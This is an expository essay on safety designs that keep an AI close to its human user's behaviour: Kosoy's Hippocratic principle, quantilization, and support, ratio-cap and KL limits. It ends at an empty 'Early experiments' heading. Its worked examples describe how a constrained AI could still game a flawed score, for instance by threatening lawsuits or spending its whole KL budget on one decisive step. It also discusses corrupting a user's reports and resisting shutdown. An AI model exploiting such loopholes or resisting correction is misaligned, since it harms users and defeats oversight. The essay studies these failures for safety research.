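# The price of safety when an AI may only do what its human user would plausibly do

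## An AI that must not do worse than its user

One family of proposals in AI safety keeps an AI system close to what its human user would do without it. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so an AI that searches freely for the highest-scoring plan may well find one that does great damage. What people ordinarily do at work is rarely catastrophic, and the same is true of an AI that chooses only among actions its user might have taken anyway. But this restriction may rule out the best available action, because the user might never take it. Vanessa Kosoy called this loss "the price of safety" in a forum discussion of the Hippocratic principle, a rule she had proposed in March 2021. Under this rule, running the AI should not leave things worse than letting the user carry on alone.

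In 2019 Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's short notice of her work, *New paper* (2019), the goal was a deep understanding of systems that learn with a human in the loop and have formal guarantees of performance and safety. She has since moved to a different proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, which she designed to learn the user's values and act on them. A later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), presents it.

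### One keyboard, two operators

In a simple example, the user and the AI share one keyboard, which the AI operates through software. At each step the AI either acts or delegates, meaning it leaves the next action to the user and observes what she does and what results. The two have exactly the same actions and take turns, so for any keystroke the AI makes, it makes sense to ask how likely the user was to make it. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a plain-language account of Kosoy's ideas, Steven Byrnes warns against picturing a person and a robot making soup together. In that case, the robot's arm movements are not the person's, and both move at once.

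The setting leaves out anything the AI might do by another route, such as exploiting a fault in the operating system it runs on. Kosoy treats that danger separately. She suggests, among other things, running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, though Byrnes notes that this is extremely inefficient.

The user's policy is the set of probabilities with which the user, working alone, would take each action in each situation. For example, a user's policy for rude emails might be to wait until morning seven times in ten, answer politely twice and send an insult once. The support of a policy is the set of actions with a probability above zero, which here includes the insult. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a raffle ticket with a one-in-fifty chance of a $100 prize has an expected value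 of $2. A prior is the set of probabilities that the AI assigns to different hypotheses about the world and the user before it has evidence. A person's prior might likewise be a 90% belief, before trying either tap in an unfamiliar bathroom, that the left one runs hot.

A trap is a state whose damage no later action can repair. Wiping the only copy of a family's photographs leads to one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) illustrates the problem with two machines that look the same, each with two buttons. One button gives a point at every press, and the other permanently moves the machine into a state where neither button gives anything. The second machine has the buttons swapped. An AI that doesn't know which machine it faces can't safely find out by experiment, because a single wrong press can't be undone, so no algorithm does well on both machines. If the user knows which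 machine it is, the AI can delegate to her once and learn the right button by observing which one she presses.

Corruption is an event after which the user's reports are no longer reliable. For example, a man's claim that he is fine to drive is unreliable after four glasses of wine, and an AI that scored its work by his answers would score best by keeping him drunk. Kosoy's earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives as examples sabotaging the channel that carries data from the operator to the AI, manipulating the operator, and replacing the operator with somebody else.

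Kosoy's 2019 paper deals with traps by assuming that the user never enters one, and that in every situation she has at least some small probability of taking the best action. These are strong assumptions. Byrnes gives Russian roulette as an example of what can go wrong. The AI delegates to the user, who plays a round and survives. If the AI treats whatever she has done as safe, it may then commit her to many more rounds. The Hippocratic principle does not require the user to be safe. Both she and the AI may fail at her task, as long as the AI doesn't make failure more likely.

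### The principle as a formula

In words, an AI satisfies the principle if it does not make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, on average and by the user's own beliefs. Kosoy's formal version is an inequality:

$$\text{for every } T:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^u_\upsilon\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^a\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

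The letter υ stands for a "universe", one complete hypothesis about how the world works, how the user behaves and what she values. μ with the subscript υ is that universe's environment, the rules by which the world responds to each action. πᵘ is the user's policy, and πᵃ is the AI's, which includes its choices to delegate. Only the user's policy has a subscript, because the AI does not know which universe it is in and has to act on one policy for all of them. V(T) is the value to the user of the state of things after some event T. The first inner expectation is how well things go on average if the user works alone, the second is how well they go on average if the AI runs, and the difference is the AI's shortfall.

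The small plus sign means that negative numbers are replaced with zero. The outer expectation averages the result over all universes, weighted by the AI's prior ζ, and ε is a small allowance.

The plus sign makes the rule much stricter than a simple average. Suppose the prior gives two universes equal probability, and value is the chance that the user's project succeeds. Without the AI, she has a 50% chance in each. The AI has a plan that would raise this to 90% in one universe and cut it to 30% in the other. The plan's average is 60%, so a rule based on a simple average would allow it. Under Kosoy's inequality, the 40-point gain counts as zero and the 20-point loss counts in full, so the average shortfall is 10 points. If the allowance is one point, the rule forbids the plan. An AI under this rule cannot offset harm in the universes where it has misread the user with benefits in the universes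 where it has read her correctly.

The rule is looser than it may look in two ways. Within a single universe, it averages over chance outcomes, so a plan can pass if it usually beats the user but occasionally does far worse. And if value runs from 0 to 1, a universe with prior probability below ε can go entirely wrong without breaking the inequality. The protection the rule gives therefore depends on how small ε is and on whether the true universe has a reasonable prior probability.

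T is the moment at which someone measures the outcome or ends the experiment. Kosoy requires it to be an event that happens with probability 1 under any policy, so that the AI can't escape the comparison by putting the event off forever. The inequality has to hold for every such T because people may switch the AI off at any moment. For example, an AI might start to re-file ten years of a user's accounts under a scheme only it can follow. The accounts would be in better order than before by Friday, but if somebody turns the AI off on Wednesday, the user is left with half a filing system that she can't read. The plan fails because it leaves her worse off when the outcome is measured on Wednesday. Kosoy used the same device in an earlier criterion, dangerousness, because without it an AI could avoid all present damage and still destroy opportunities that a better AI could have used later.

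That leads to her argument for running such an AI at all. Suppose someone already has a Hippocratic AI and can either run it or keep thinking about other designs. The user might keep thinking without the AI, so that option is already part of the baseline that the AI may not fall below. Running the AI is therefore at least as good as continuing to think, by the user's own standards, to within ε.

The informal rule averages over the user's beliefs, but the inequality averages over the AI's prior, so the two do not quite match. If the prior is badly out of line with what the user believes, an AI can satisfy the inequality and still look like a bad bet to her. Kosoy's earlier essay offers a way to connect the two. There the AI's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as calibrated (roughly, what she thinks is 30% likely happens about 30% of the time), and Kosoy proves that the AI then approaches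 the best possible performance as judged by her beliefs. If the user is wrong about the world, the guarantee is relative to her mistaken beliefs, which Kosoy thinks is arguably the best anyone can expect.

Her argument also applies to shutdown and repair. If the user wants to alter the AI and the alteration would help, resisting it would leave the user worse off than having no AI, so a Hippocratic AI should not resist unless it can establish with high confidence that resistance is harmless. All this presupposes that the AI has some reliable information, however incomplete, about the user's policy and preferences. Byrnes is suspicious of deriving good behaviour around an off-switch from a general performance guarantee, without tackling the off-switch problem itself. It seems too easy to him, though he says he cannot point to a particular flaw. Kosoy answers with an analogy to cryptography,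 where a proof covers every possible attack within its assumptions, so nobody has to list the attacks. The analogy is fair, but the argument then depends entirely on the assumptions and on whether anyone can prove such a guarantee for a really capable learning system, which is mostly what Byrnes doubts.

### "Obviously it is limiting"

The AI can trivially obey the principle by delegating every time. Its policy then produces exactly what the user's policy produces, so the shortfall is zero for every T, but the AI contributes nothing. Kosoy's 2019 paper contains a case that shows how much reward this can waste. All the actions are safe, some earn more reward than others, and the user picks at random. If there are two buttons, one worth a point and the other worth nothing, an AI that always delegates collects half a point per round on average for as long as it runs. An AI that watches for a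 while and then presses the better button itself collects nearly a full point.

Kosoy therefore specifies an AI that maximizes the user's expected utility, which it has to estimate, subject to the Hippocratic principle. To show that such an AI could beat constant delegation, she sketched a method that uses quantilization, in which the AI samples from the better part of the user's range of behaviour over successive short periods. When a commenter asked what distribution the AI would sample from, Kosoy answered that it was the user's policy. The commenter then asked whether this was limiting, since the AI could take only actions that the user would take, or whether Kosoy was assuming that the user's policy gave every possible action some probability.

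"Obviously it is limiting, but this is the price of safety," she replied, and went on to qualify the concession.

She pointed out that quantilization was only an existence proof, not her definition of the AI. It shows that at least one strategy satisfies the principle and does better than delegating. This limits what the commenter's objection proves, because the principle compares outcomes and doesn't restrict which actions the AI may take. The restriction to user-like actions comes from quantilization, and the reason for it is that an AI unsure what the user values has few better signs that an action is tolerable than that the user might have taken it. If quantilization satisfies the principle, the best strategy that satisfies it is at least as good, judged by the AI's own expectations. By that measure, following the principle need not lose more value than quantilization does.

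Kosoy added that better strategies might exist, depending on the prior. If an AI's prior excludes the hypotheses under which an unfamiliar action does harm, the AI could take that action and still satisfy the inequality, even if the user would never take it. Her example was an AI that assumes its user to be quasi-rational, which roughly means that the user acts imperfectly but well enough for their behaviour to carry information about what is good. She did not describe how the AI would use this assumption.

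Kosoy called the support "not really the important part". A user might press any key at any time, if only by accident, so every keystroke may well be in the support. But a long plan can be practically out of reach even when each step is fairly ordinary. Suppose a clever plan takes twenty steps, and at each step the user has a one in ten chance of doing what the plan needs. Her chance of carrying out the whole plan is one in 10²⁰. An AI that drew a hundred samples of her behaviour and picked the best would find the plan with a probability of at most one in 10¹⁸.

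Kosoy did not attach a quantity to her phrase. The natural one is a difference between two policies, with the user's true utility as the measure of value:

price of safety = value of the best unrestricted policy − value of the restricted policy

Suppose the user alone would succeed at a task 40 times in 100, an AI under the restriction 55 times, and the best possible policy 90 times. The price of safety is then 35 successes in 100, even though the restricted AI succeeds 15 more times than the user would alone. The comparison uses true value, not reported value, so an AI can't improve its result by corrupting the user's reports. If it persuades her to report success every time but really succeeds 5 times in 100, its value is 5. The principle by itself sets no upper limit on the price. An AI that always delegates to the user satisfies it, and in this example the price is 50 successes in 100.

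## What counts as an action the user would plausibly take

The commenter's phrase, "actions that the user would take", can mean at least four rules, which permit very different things. Suppose a customer hasn't paid an invoice. Working alone, the user sends a polite reminder 60% of the time, phones 30% of the time, offers a discount for prompt payment 9% of the time and threatens to sue 1% of the time. She knows the password to the customer's bank account but never uses it to take the money. An AI now handles the invoices and scores each action by how fast the money arrives. Theft scores highest on that flawed measure, followed by the threat, the discount, the phone call and the reminder.

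Suppose the user threatens to sue over 1% of invoices. Under a support rule, the AI may take any action the user has some chance of taking, at any frequency, so it would threaten to sue over every invoice. A threshold rule allows only actions whose probability under the user's policy is above some level. If that level is 5%, the AI may not threaten to sue and would offer a discount every time. A ratio cap limits how often the AI may take each action, to at most 1/φ times the action's probability under the user's policy. If φ is 0.1, the AI may threaten to sue 10% of the time, and it would offer the discount the other 90%.

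A KL budget limits the policy as a whole. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is a measure of how improbable one policy's behaviour is under another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^a\,\|\,\pi^u)=\sum_x \pi^a(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi^a(x)}{\pi^u(x)}$$

For each action x, the formula divides the AI's probability by the user's and takes the logarithm, then averages the results, weighting each action by the AI's probability of taking it. The result is zero if the two policies are the same and infinite if the AI ever does something the user never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, describe it as the amount of evidence an observer could expect to get that the AI, not the user, was acting.

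The table gives the highest frequency that each rule allows for each action, with a KL budget of ln 10, or about 2.3.

| Action | User alone | Support | Threshold of 5% | Cap of 10 times | KL budget of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phone call | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Discount | 9% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Threat to sue | 1% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 64% |
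| Theft | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns differ even though both use a factor of ten. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) places both quantities in one family of measures, in which KL divergence has order 1 and the logarithm of the largest ratio has order infinity. The measure never falls as the order rises, so capping the ratio at ten guarantees a KL divergence of at most ln 10. A KL divergence of at most ln 10 doesn't guarantee that every ratio is within the cap, because KL divergence is an average. A policy can go far over the cap on one action and still meet the KL limit by staying close to the user on the rest.

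Research on offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system on a fixed record of somebody's behaviour, uses the word "support" for two of these rules. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) requires the new policy to give zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the recorded policy. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) counts an action as supported only if its probability is above a threshold. Under both definitions, the system may choose any action inside the support.

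That freedom matters a lot when the recorded behaviour is poor. Mao and colleagues prove that if a policy must stay close to the recorded one, by KL divergence among other measures, it can improve on the recorded performance only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the limit tightens. A system held close to a bad performer therefore stays bad, even if the record contains the best action. A support rule doesn't limit improvement in this way, so its price of safety is lower, but in the invoice example it also allows the AI to threaten a lawsuit every time.

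### Why stop at the edge of the support

All four rules forbid the theft. The formal justification is a theorem that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, credits to Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers. Carey divides the true value of an action into an explicit score, which the AI is given, and a hidden part that the designers failed to write down. The only information the AI has about the hidden part is that, averaged over the user's own behaviour, it is no worse than some loss k. *When to use quantilization*, an informal essay on the same result, gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes she often makes herself.

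Suppose k is $5 per invoice and no action has hidden benefits. Threats are 1% of what the user does, so a threat can't do more than $500 of hidden harm on average, or her overall average would be worse than $5. Likewise, a phone call can't do more than about $17. The theft has no such limit, because she never does it and its harm adds nothing to her average, whether it is $10 or $10 billion. Carey's proof consists of this observation. For any policy that gives some probability to an action outside the support, we can assign that action a hidden loss of m and every other action zero. The premise about the user holds for every m, but the policy's expected loss grows without limit as m grows.

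The argument assumes that the user's own behaviour does limited harm on average, that hidden harm has no upper limit, and that the AI knows nothing else about the harm. If the designers know that no action can do more than $100 of hidden harm, an AI that picks the highest-scoring action loses at most $100 to such harm, and the boundary between actions the user might take and actions the user never would has no special importance. The theorem also doesn't cover an AI with good reason to think that an unfamiliar action is harmless. It describes the worst case and does not imply that unfamiliar actions are harmful.

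Hidden benefits are a bigger problem for the support rule. Suppose they can also be unlimited. The user's phone calls might do enormous unrecorded good and her reminders enormous unrecorded damage, with the two canceling out as long as she keeps to her usual mix. An AI that sends more reminders and makes fewer calls stays within the support but can do unlimited harm. Carey shows that in this case only exact imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this as the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, where ordinary actions can have large and complicated consequences. For a narrow task, it seems more reasonable to assume that the hidden effects are mostly harmful.

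In the one-sided case, the most harm an action can do is k divided by the user's probability of taking it. The limit is $500 for an action she takes one time in a hundred and $5 billion for one she takes one time in a billion. Protection therefore fades steadily as actions get rarer and is close to nothing well before the edge of the support, so crossing that edge isn't a sudden change from safe to dangerous.

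An exact support rule is useless for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, because the chance that a driver turns the wheel to exactly 14.2 degrees, or any other exact angle, is zero. As Carey notes, an algorithm that picks one action then has no lower limit on its performance, even if it picks by a weighted sum of the score and similarity to the user. Mao and colleagues allow actions within a small distance of recorded ones. This works if similar actions have similar effects, which is a reasonable assumption for a steering wheel but much less so for a keyboard, where a command that deletes one folder can differ by a single character from one that deletes the whole disk.

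### Plausible steps and plausible plans

At a keyboard, then, a rule that allows any action with nonzero probability under the user's policy may forbid nothing, and Kosoy's point about long plans matters more. A plan of 20 steps, each with a probability of 0.2 under that policy, has a total probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴.

A rule applied to one step at a time doesn't account for how unlikely the whole plan is. Each step has a probability of 0.2, well above a 5% threshold. If the AI may make each step up to five times as likely, it can raise every step's probability to 1 and carry out the entire plan with certainty. If the same cap applies to the whole plan, the plan's probability rises only to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so in practice the AI would never carry it out.

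Judging each step separately can miss harm that comes from the combination. An accounts clerk may add a supplier, change a supplier's bank details and approve a payment several times a week. If she does all three within ten minutes, for a supplier that doesn't exist, she is committing fraud. Her ordinary work is good evidence that each step is harmless, but almost no evidence about that sequence. Carey therefore treats a whole policy as the "action" when a task has many steps. Limits on single steps are enough if the total harm is the sum of the harm at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Kosoy's extension of quantilization to many-step problems, relies on an assumption of this kind.

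The AI need not avoid every improbable sequence of actions. If the user has five equally likely options at each of 20 steps, every possible sequence has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, including a normal afternoon's work. An absolute threshold on sequences would forbid all of them. The relevant measure is how much more likely the AI makes a particular sequence than the user does, so a ratio cap or a KL budget suits a long plan better than a probability threshold.

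A ratio cap and a KL budget still give very different results. KL divergence adds up over independent steps, as van Erven and Harremoës show, so an AI certain to carry out the 20-step plan would have a divergence of 20 × ln 5, or about 32, far over a budget of 2.3. But the AI can stay within that budget by following the plan about 8% of the time and behaving exactly like the user otherwise. A cap of ten times the user's probability would limit the same plan to about one chance in 10¹³. Kosoy was right to say that quantilization will never follow such sequences, but only because a quantilizer obeys a ratio cap, so her claim doesn't extend to an AI under a KL budget.

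Cohen and colleagues advise people who train language models to consider the total KL divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). A limit on the average allows a larger total in a longer conversation, and the AI can concentrate that total on a few decisive steps. Even under a fixed limit on the total, an AI can copy the user for months, which adds no KL divergence, and then use up the whole limit on one decision.

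*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) defines, without comparing probabilities, what a trusted person would never do. The agent believes that a huge loss is possible, although its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. Whenever its predicted value falls too low, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimizing never sets off an event with a sufficiently short description unless a mentor has already done so. "Someone logs in to a customer's bank account" is probably short enough. The proof doesn't cover harms that need a long description, or events that a mentor has already set off, even by mistake.

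### Comparing the measures of closeness

According to *LASER* (2026), a method for offline reinforcement learning, a closeness limit may fail to block actions outside the support or may hold back improvement, depending on which statistical distance it uses. For safety, the most important property of a distance measure is how heavily it penalizes making a rare action common.

An AI can occasionally take an action its user would almost never take while adding fairly little KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, estimate that if the user takes an action with a tiny probability q, taking it a fraction α of the time adds about α ln(α/q). For a one-in-a-million action taken once in a thousand times, that is about 0.007. If a flawed score gives the action a million points, the AI gains about a thousand points on average for almost no KL divergence. Kwa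 and colleagues also prove a result for scores with a heavy tail under the user's policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. For any average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that score within that limit. If the extreme scores come from errors, the higher average may reflect no real improvement.

A KL penalty gives more protection when the score's errors are limited in size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) derives a bound from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the score's errors lie within a range of width M, a policy at KL divergence d from the user's can raise the average error by at most M√(d/2). When d is 0.02, this is a tenth of M, which is a useful limit. When d is 2.3, it is slightly more than M, which is uninformative because no policy could raise the average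 error by more than M anyway. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty keeps bad behaviour rare only if it was rare to begin with and the KL divergence is small.

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare actions more heavily than KL divergence does, because it squares the ratios before averaging them over the user's policy. In the invoice example, the policy that threatens 10% of the time and the one that threatens 64% of the time have the same KL divergence from the user, but their chi-squared divergences are 9 and about 40. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend this measure and apply it to the situations a policy leads to together with the actions it takes there. A driver who takes one unusual turn and then drives normally has changed very few actions but may spend the rest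 of the day in another town. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the flawed score correlates with the true one under the user's behaviour, a penalty of this kind gives a lower bound on the true improvement.

Total variation distance is the worst of these choices. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, so shifting a percentage point of probability to a phone call counts the same as shifting it to theft. An AI with a limit of 0.1 would therefore steal from 10% of customers and send that many fewer reminders. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the best-scoring policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed score. If it raised the probability of any other action, the AI could shift a little of the added probability to an optimal one, which would improve the score without increasing the distance.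 This is true even if the AI knows the user's policy perfectly. The policy that steals from one customer in ten is at a distance of only 0.1 from the user's, while the policy that mixes discounts with occasional threats is at 0.9, even though it takes only actions she has taken herself.

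## Choosing among the user's better actions: what quantilization gains and gives up

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper as an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always takes the action it rates highest. MIRI's announcement of the paper gives the example of a maximizer that trades on the stock market to make money and causes a crash because its goal doesn't account for crashes. A quantilizer rates actions the same way but picks at random from the higher-rated actions its user might take.

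### How a quantilizer chooses

Suppose a shopkeeper orders stock once a week, and an AI takes over the job. Value runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best week the shop could have. The AI estimates the value of each order from the shop's sales software, and its estimates are right except when an order is typed into the wrong field. The shopkeeper makes this mistake about one week in a hundred. When it happens, no goods arrive, but the software records a nearly perfect week.

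| Action | User's probability | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat last week's order | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: adjust it for the season | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: work it out from past sales | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D: type it into the wrong field | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0 |
| E: work it out from a weather model | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The AI ranks the actions by apparent value, which gives the order E, D, C, B, A. It then works down the list, adding up the user's probabilities, until the total reaches the quantilization fraction φ. With φ at 0.1, E adds nothing, D adds 0.01 and C adds 0.09, so the AI stops at C. It picks from this group at random, in the same proportions as the user. She takes C nine times as often as D, so the AI takes C 90% of the time and D 10%.

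If adding an action's full probability would push the total past φ, only the part needed to reach φ counts. With φ at 0.05, the group contains D's 0.01 and 0.04 of C's 0.09, so the AI takes D 20% of the time and C 80%. With φ at 1, it copies the user exactly. As φ approaches zero, it ends up taking the action that looks best among those she might take.

An AI that can imitate the user well can quantilize without a list of her possible actions. It draws 1,000 samples of what she might do, scores them and picks one of the best 100 at random, which approximates a φ of 0.1. Very small fractions are impractical, since a φ of one in a billion takes billions of samples. A system might be trained to sample directly from the top fraction, but according to a reply in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

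### The same cap on harm and on success

The group from which the AI picks has a total probability of φ under the user's policy. To turn it into a policy of its own, the AI divides each probability in the group by φ. For every action x, therefore,

$$\pi^q(x)\le\frac{\pi^u(x)}{\phi}$$

where π with the superscript q is the quantilizer's policy and π with the superscript u is, as before, the user's. This is the ratio cap from the invoice example.

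Now let c(x) be the harm that action x does, which may be zero but not negative, and let ε be the user's own average harm. Multiplying both sides of the cap by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_x \pi^q(x)\,c(x)\le\frac{1}{\phi}\sum_x \pi^u(x)\,c(x)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\phi}$$

A quantilizer with φ at 0.1 does at most ten times the user's average harm, and one with φ at 0.01 does at most a hundred times. The bound doesn't depend on the ranking, so it holds even if the scores are nonsense or rigged to favour the worst actions. The designers need only a limit on how much harm the user does on average, and don't need to know which actions are harmful.

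The cap also addresses an old objection to agents that accept any plan that is good enough, which is that such an agent might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would very likely produce something good enough. MIRI's announcement points out that a quantilizer avoids this if building a maximizer would be bizarre for the user. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems that arise for agents that are part of the world they act on, says that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. A shopkeeper will almost never write an optimization program, but a software engineer may do so routinely, and then the cap gives little protection.

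The same inequality limits the AI's chance of success. If c(x) is the chance that action x succeeds, instead of the harm it does, the sum on the right is the user's own probability of success, s, and the quantilizer's is at most s/φ. This bound is most restrictive on hard problems, where s is small. Suppose a chemist has one chance in 10,000 of finding a working catalyst this month. With φ at 0.1, the AI has at most one chance in 1,000, however good its judgment of chemistry. To have even odds, it would need a φ of 1 in 5,000 or less, and its expected harm could then be up to 5,000 times the chemist's, or more with a smaller φ.

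A quantilizer can be nearly certain to succeed only if φ is no larger than s, so the harm bound can't be lower than ε/s. Suppose the chemist's chance of causing a disastrous accident in the month is one in a million. A quantilizer that was nearly certain to find the catalyst could have up to a 1% chance of causing the accident. If her chance of an accident were one in 100 million, the limit would be 0.01%. Quantilization therefore suits problems that the user is far more likely to solve by luck than to cause a catastrophe by accident while attempting.

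On everyday tasks, the success cap hardly matters. If a user succeeds 40% of the time, the cap does not constrain a quantilizer whose φ is 0.4 or less. Most of the lost performance on these tasks comes from actions the user never takes and from errors in the scores, as the shopkeeper's case shows.

### The two parts of the price

The shopkeeper working alone gets an average value of 0.552. The best unrestricted policy, taking E every week, is worth 0.99, so the price of safety is 0.99 minus the value the restricted AI achieves.

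| φ | What the AI does | Apparent value | True value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the user | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | B 75%, C 22.5%, D 2.5% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | C 90%, D 10% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | C 80%, D 20% | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | D 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.99 |

The best fraction is 0.1, where the price is 0.27, including 0.19 from the gap between E and C. The shopkeeper never bases her orders on a weather model, so a quantilizer based on her behaviour won't either, whatever the value of φ. Closing that gap would take a different base distribution or some reason to believe that E is harmless; better scores would not close it.

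The other 0.08 is the gap between taking C every week and taking it nine weeks in ten. The AI loses this because it can't tell that D is worse than C, since both look good and D looks better. If it learned that D is worthless and kept φ at 0.1, it would take C 90% of the time and B the other 10%, for a value of 0.78. It could then safely lower φ to 0.09, take C every week and get 0.80. Better information about the score's errors therefore removes a bad action from the group and also makes a smaller φ safe.

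The apparent value keeps rising as φ falls, even to the point where the shop receives no goods. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that, when turned, seemingly improves performance while increasing risk, until a failure that may be sudden. In this example, the true value drops below the user's own at a φ of about 0.03, but the software's reports would not show it. Someone who tuned φ by those reports would keep lowering it below 0.1, even though doing so reduces the true value.

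### What Taylor proved

Taylor's guarantee adds the harm bound to the score. Let U be apparent value and V true value. If no action is better than it looks, and the user's average hidden harm is at most ε (the quantity that Carey calls k), then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^q}[V]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi^q}[U]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\phi}$$

The only hidden harm in the shopkeeper's case is D's 0.95, and she does D 1% of the time, so ε is 0.0095. With φ at 0.1, the guarantee is 0.815 − 0.095, or 0.72. This equals the true value because all the hidden harm is in the top-ranked action. If the harm were lower on the list, the AI would do better than its guarantee.

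This also means a quantilizer is sure to meet Kosoy's requirement that the AI shouldn't do worse than the user if its gain in apparent value is at least ε(1/φ − 1). With φ at 0.1, the gain is about 0.25 and the threshold is about 0.09, so the requirement is met. With φ at 0.01, the gain is 0.39 but the threshold is 0.94, so this condition no longer guarantees that the requirement is met.

She proves that no other policy has a better guarantee under the same assumptions. The proof considers any policy that takes only actions the user might take, with 1/φ as the largest factor by which it raises an action's probability. All the hidden harm might be in the action raised by that factor, and then the policy's average harm would be ε/φ, the same as the quantilizer's limit. So a policy can lower its worst-case harm only by lowering its largest factor. Among policies with the same largest factor,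 the quantilizer has the highest apparent value, because it raises the probabilities of the top-ranked actions as far as the cap allows and drops the rest. In the discussion of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, a commenter summarizes the theorem as saying that if all you know about the true costs is that a base policy has a bounded expected loss, you can't do better than quantilization.

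The guarantee depends heavily on the first premise, that no action is better than it looks. Carey extends it to hidden benefits of at most some amount c, and the guarantee then falls by a further (1 − φ)c/φ, which is nine times c when φ is 0.1. The user's common actions might do a little unrecorded good, which could offset a lot of harm from her rare ones and leave her average unchanged. The quantilizer would then drop the common actions and keep the harmful rare ones. Suppose each of the shopkeeper's orders might have a hidden benefit of up to 0.02. The guarantee at a φ of 0.1 falls from 0.72 to 0.54, below the 0.552 that exact imitation guarantees. The gentler quantilizer with φ at 0.4 still guarantees 0.60, so small hidden benefits favour weaker optimization, and only larger ones rule optimization out.

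Carey also considers the case where hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits are not. Quantilization then has no advantage. For any quantilizer that never takes some of the user's actions, the worst case puts the maximum harm on everything it does and a huge benefit on something it leaves out, so the user's average still looks acceptable. The quantilizer then risks the same harm as a maximizer but has a lower score to offset it. Plain optimization gives the best guarantee if the maximum harm is small compared with what optimization gains, and exact imitation gives the best guarantee otherwise.

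An intermediate case between these theorems is one where the harm any action can do is bounded and no action has hidden benefits. The quantilizer's loss is then at most the smaller of ε/φ and that bound, so it may still have a better guarantee than a maximizer. The shopkeeper's problem is an example. A maximizer restricted to her support takes D and gets nothing, and a bound of 0.95 on the harm of any single action doesn't help it.

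*When to use quantilization* adds that a quantilizer is worth using only if the task needs just a moderate improvement on the human demonstrator and some fairly common actions score well above her average. If actions barely differ in score, every departure from imitation risks harm for almost no gain.

### Choosing the fraction

The optimality theorem shows that some quantilizer has the best guarantee, but not which φ to use. The best φ depends on ε, which the designers have to estimate. If the shopkeeper's designers estimate ε correctly at 0.0095 and maximize the guaranteed value, they choose a φ of 0.1. If they guess 0.05, about five times the real figure, they choose 0.4 and get a true value of 0.63, a loss of 0.09. But if they guess 0.001, about a tenth of the real figure, the guarantee appears highest at a φ of 0.01, and they lose everything.

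Overestimating the user's hidden harm therefore seems sensible, at least when underestimating it could be so much worse. But the harm is hard to estimate from her record. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 weeks, a ten-year record will probably not contain one. We therefore can't use such a record to tell a user whose chance of disaster is zero from one whose weekly chance is one in 10,000, yet a quantilizer with φ at 0.001 may raise the second user's chance to one in ten. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty more generally, in the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how anyone could estimate the expected error.

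If designers know something about how errors behave, rules other than quantilization become competitive. To prevent the runaway scores that Kwa and colleagues proved possible under a KL limit, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with a member of the Rényi family that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The average score then cannot grow without limit at a fixed budget, provided the scores' tails satisfy a mild condition. The best policy drops low-scoring actions, as a quantilizer does, but raises the probabilities of the rest by amounts that depend on their scores. A hard cap on the ratios is less flexible, but its guarantee needs no assumption about tails.

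### Early experiments

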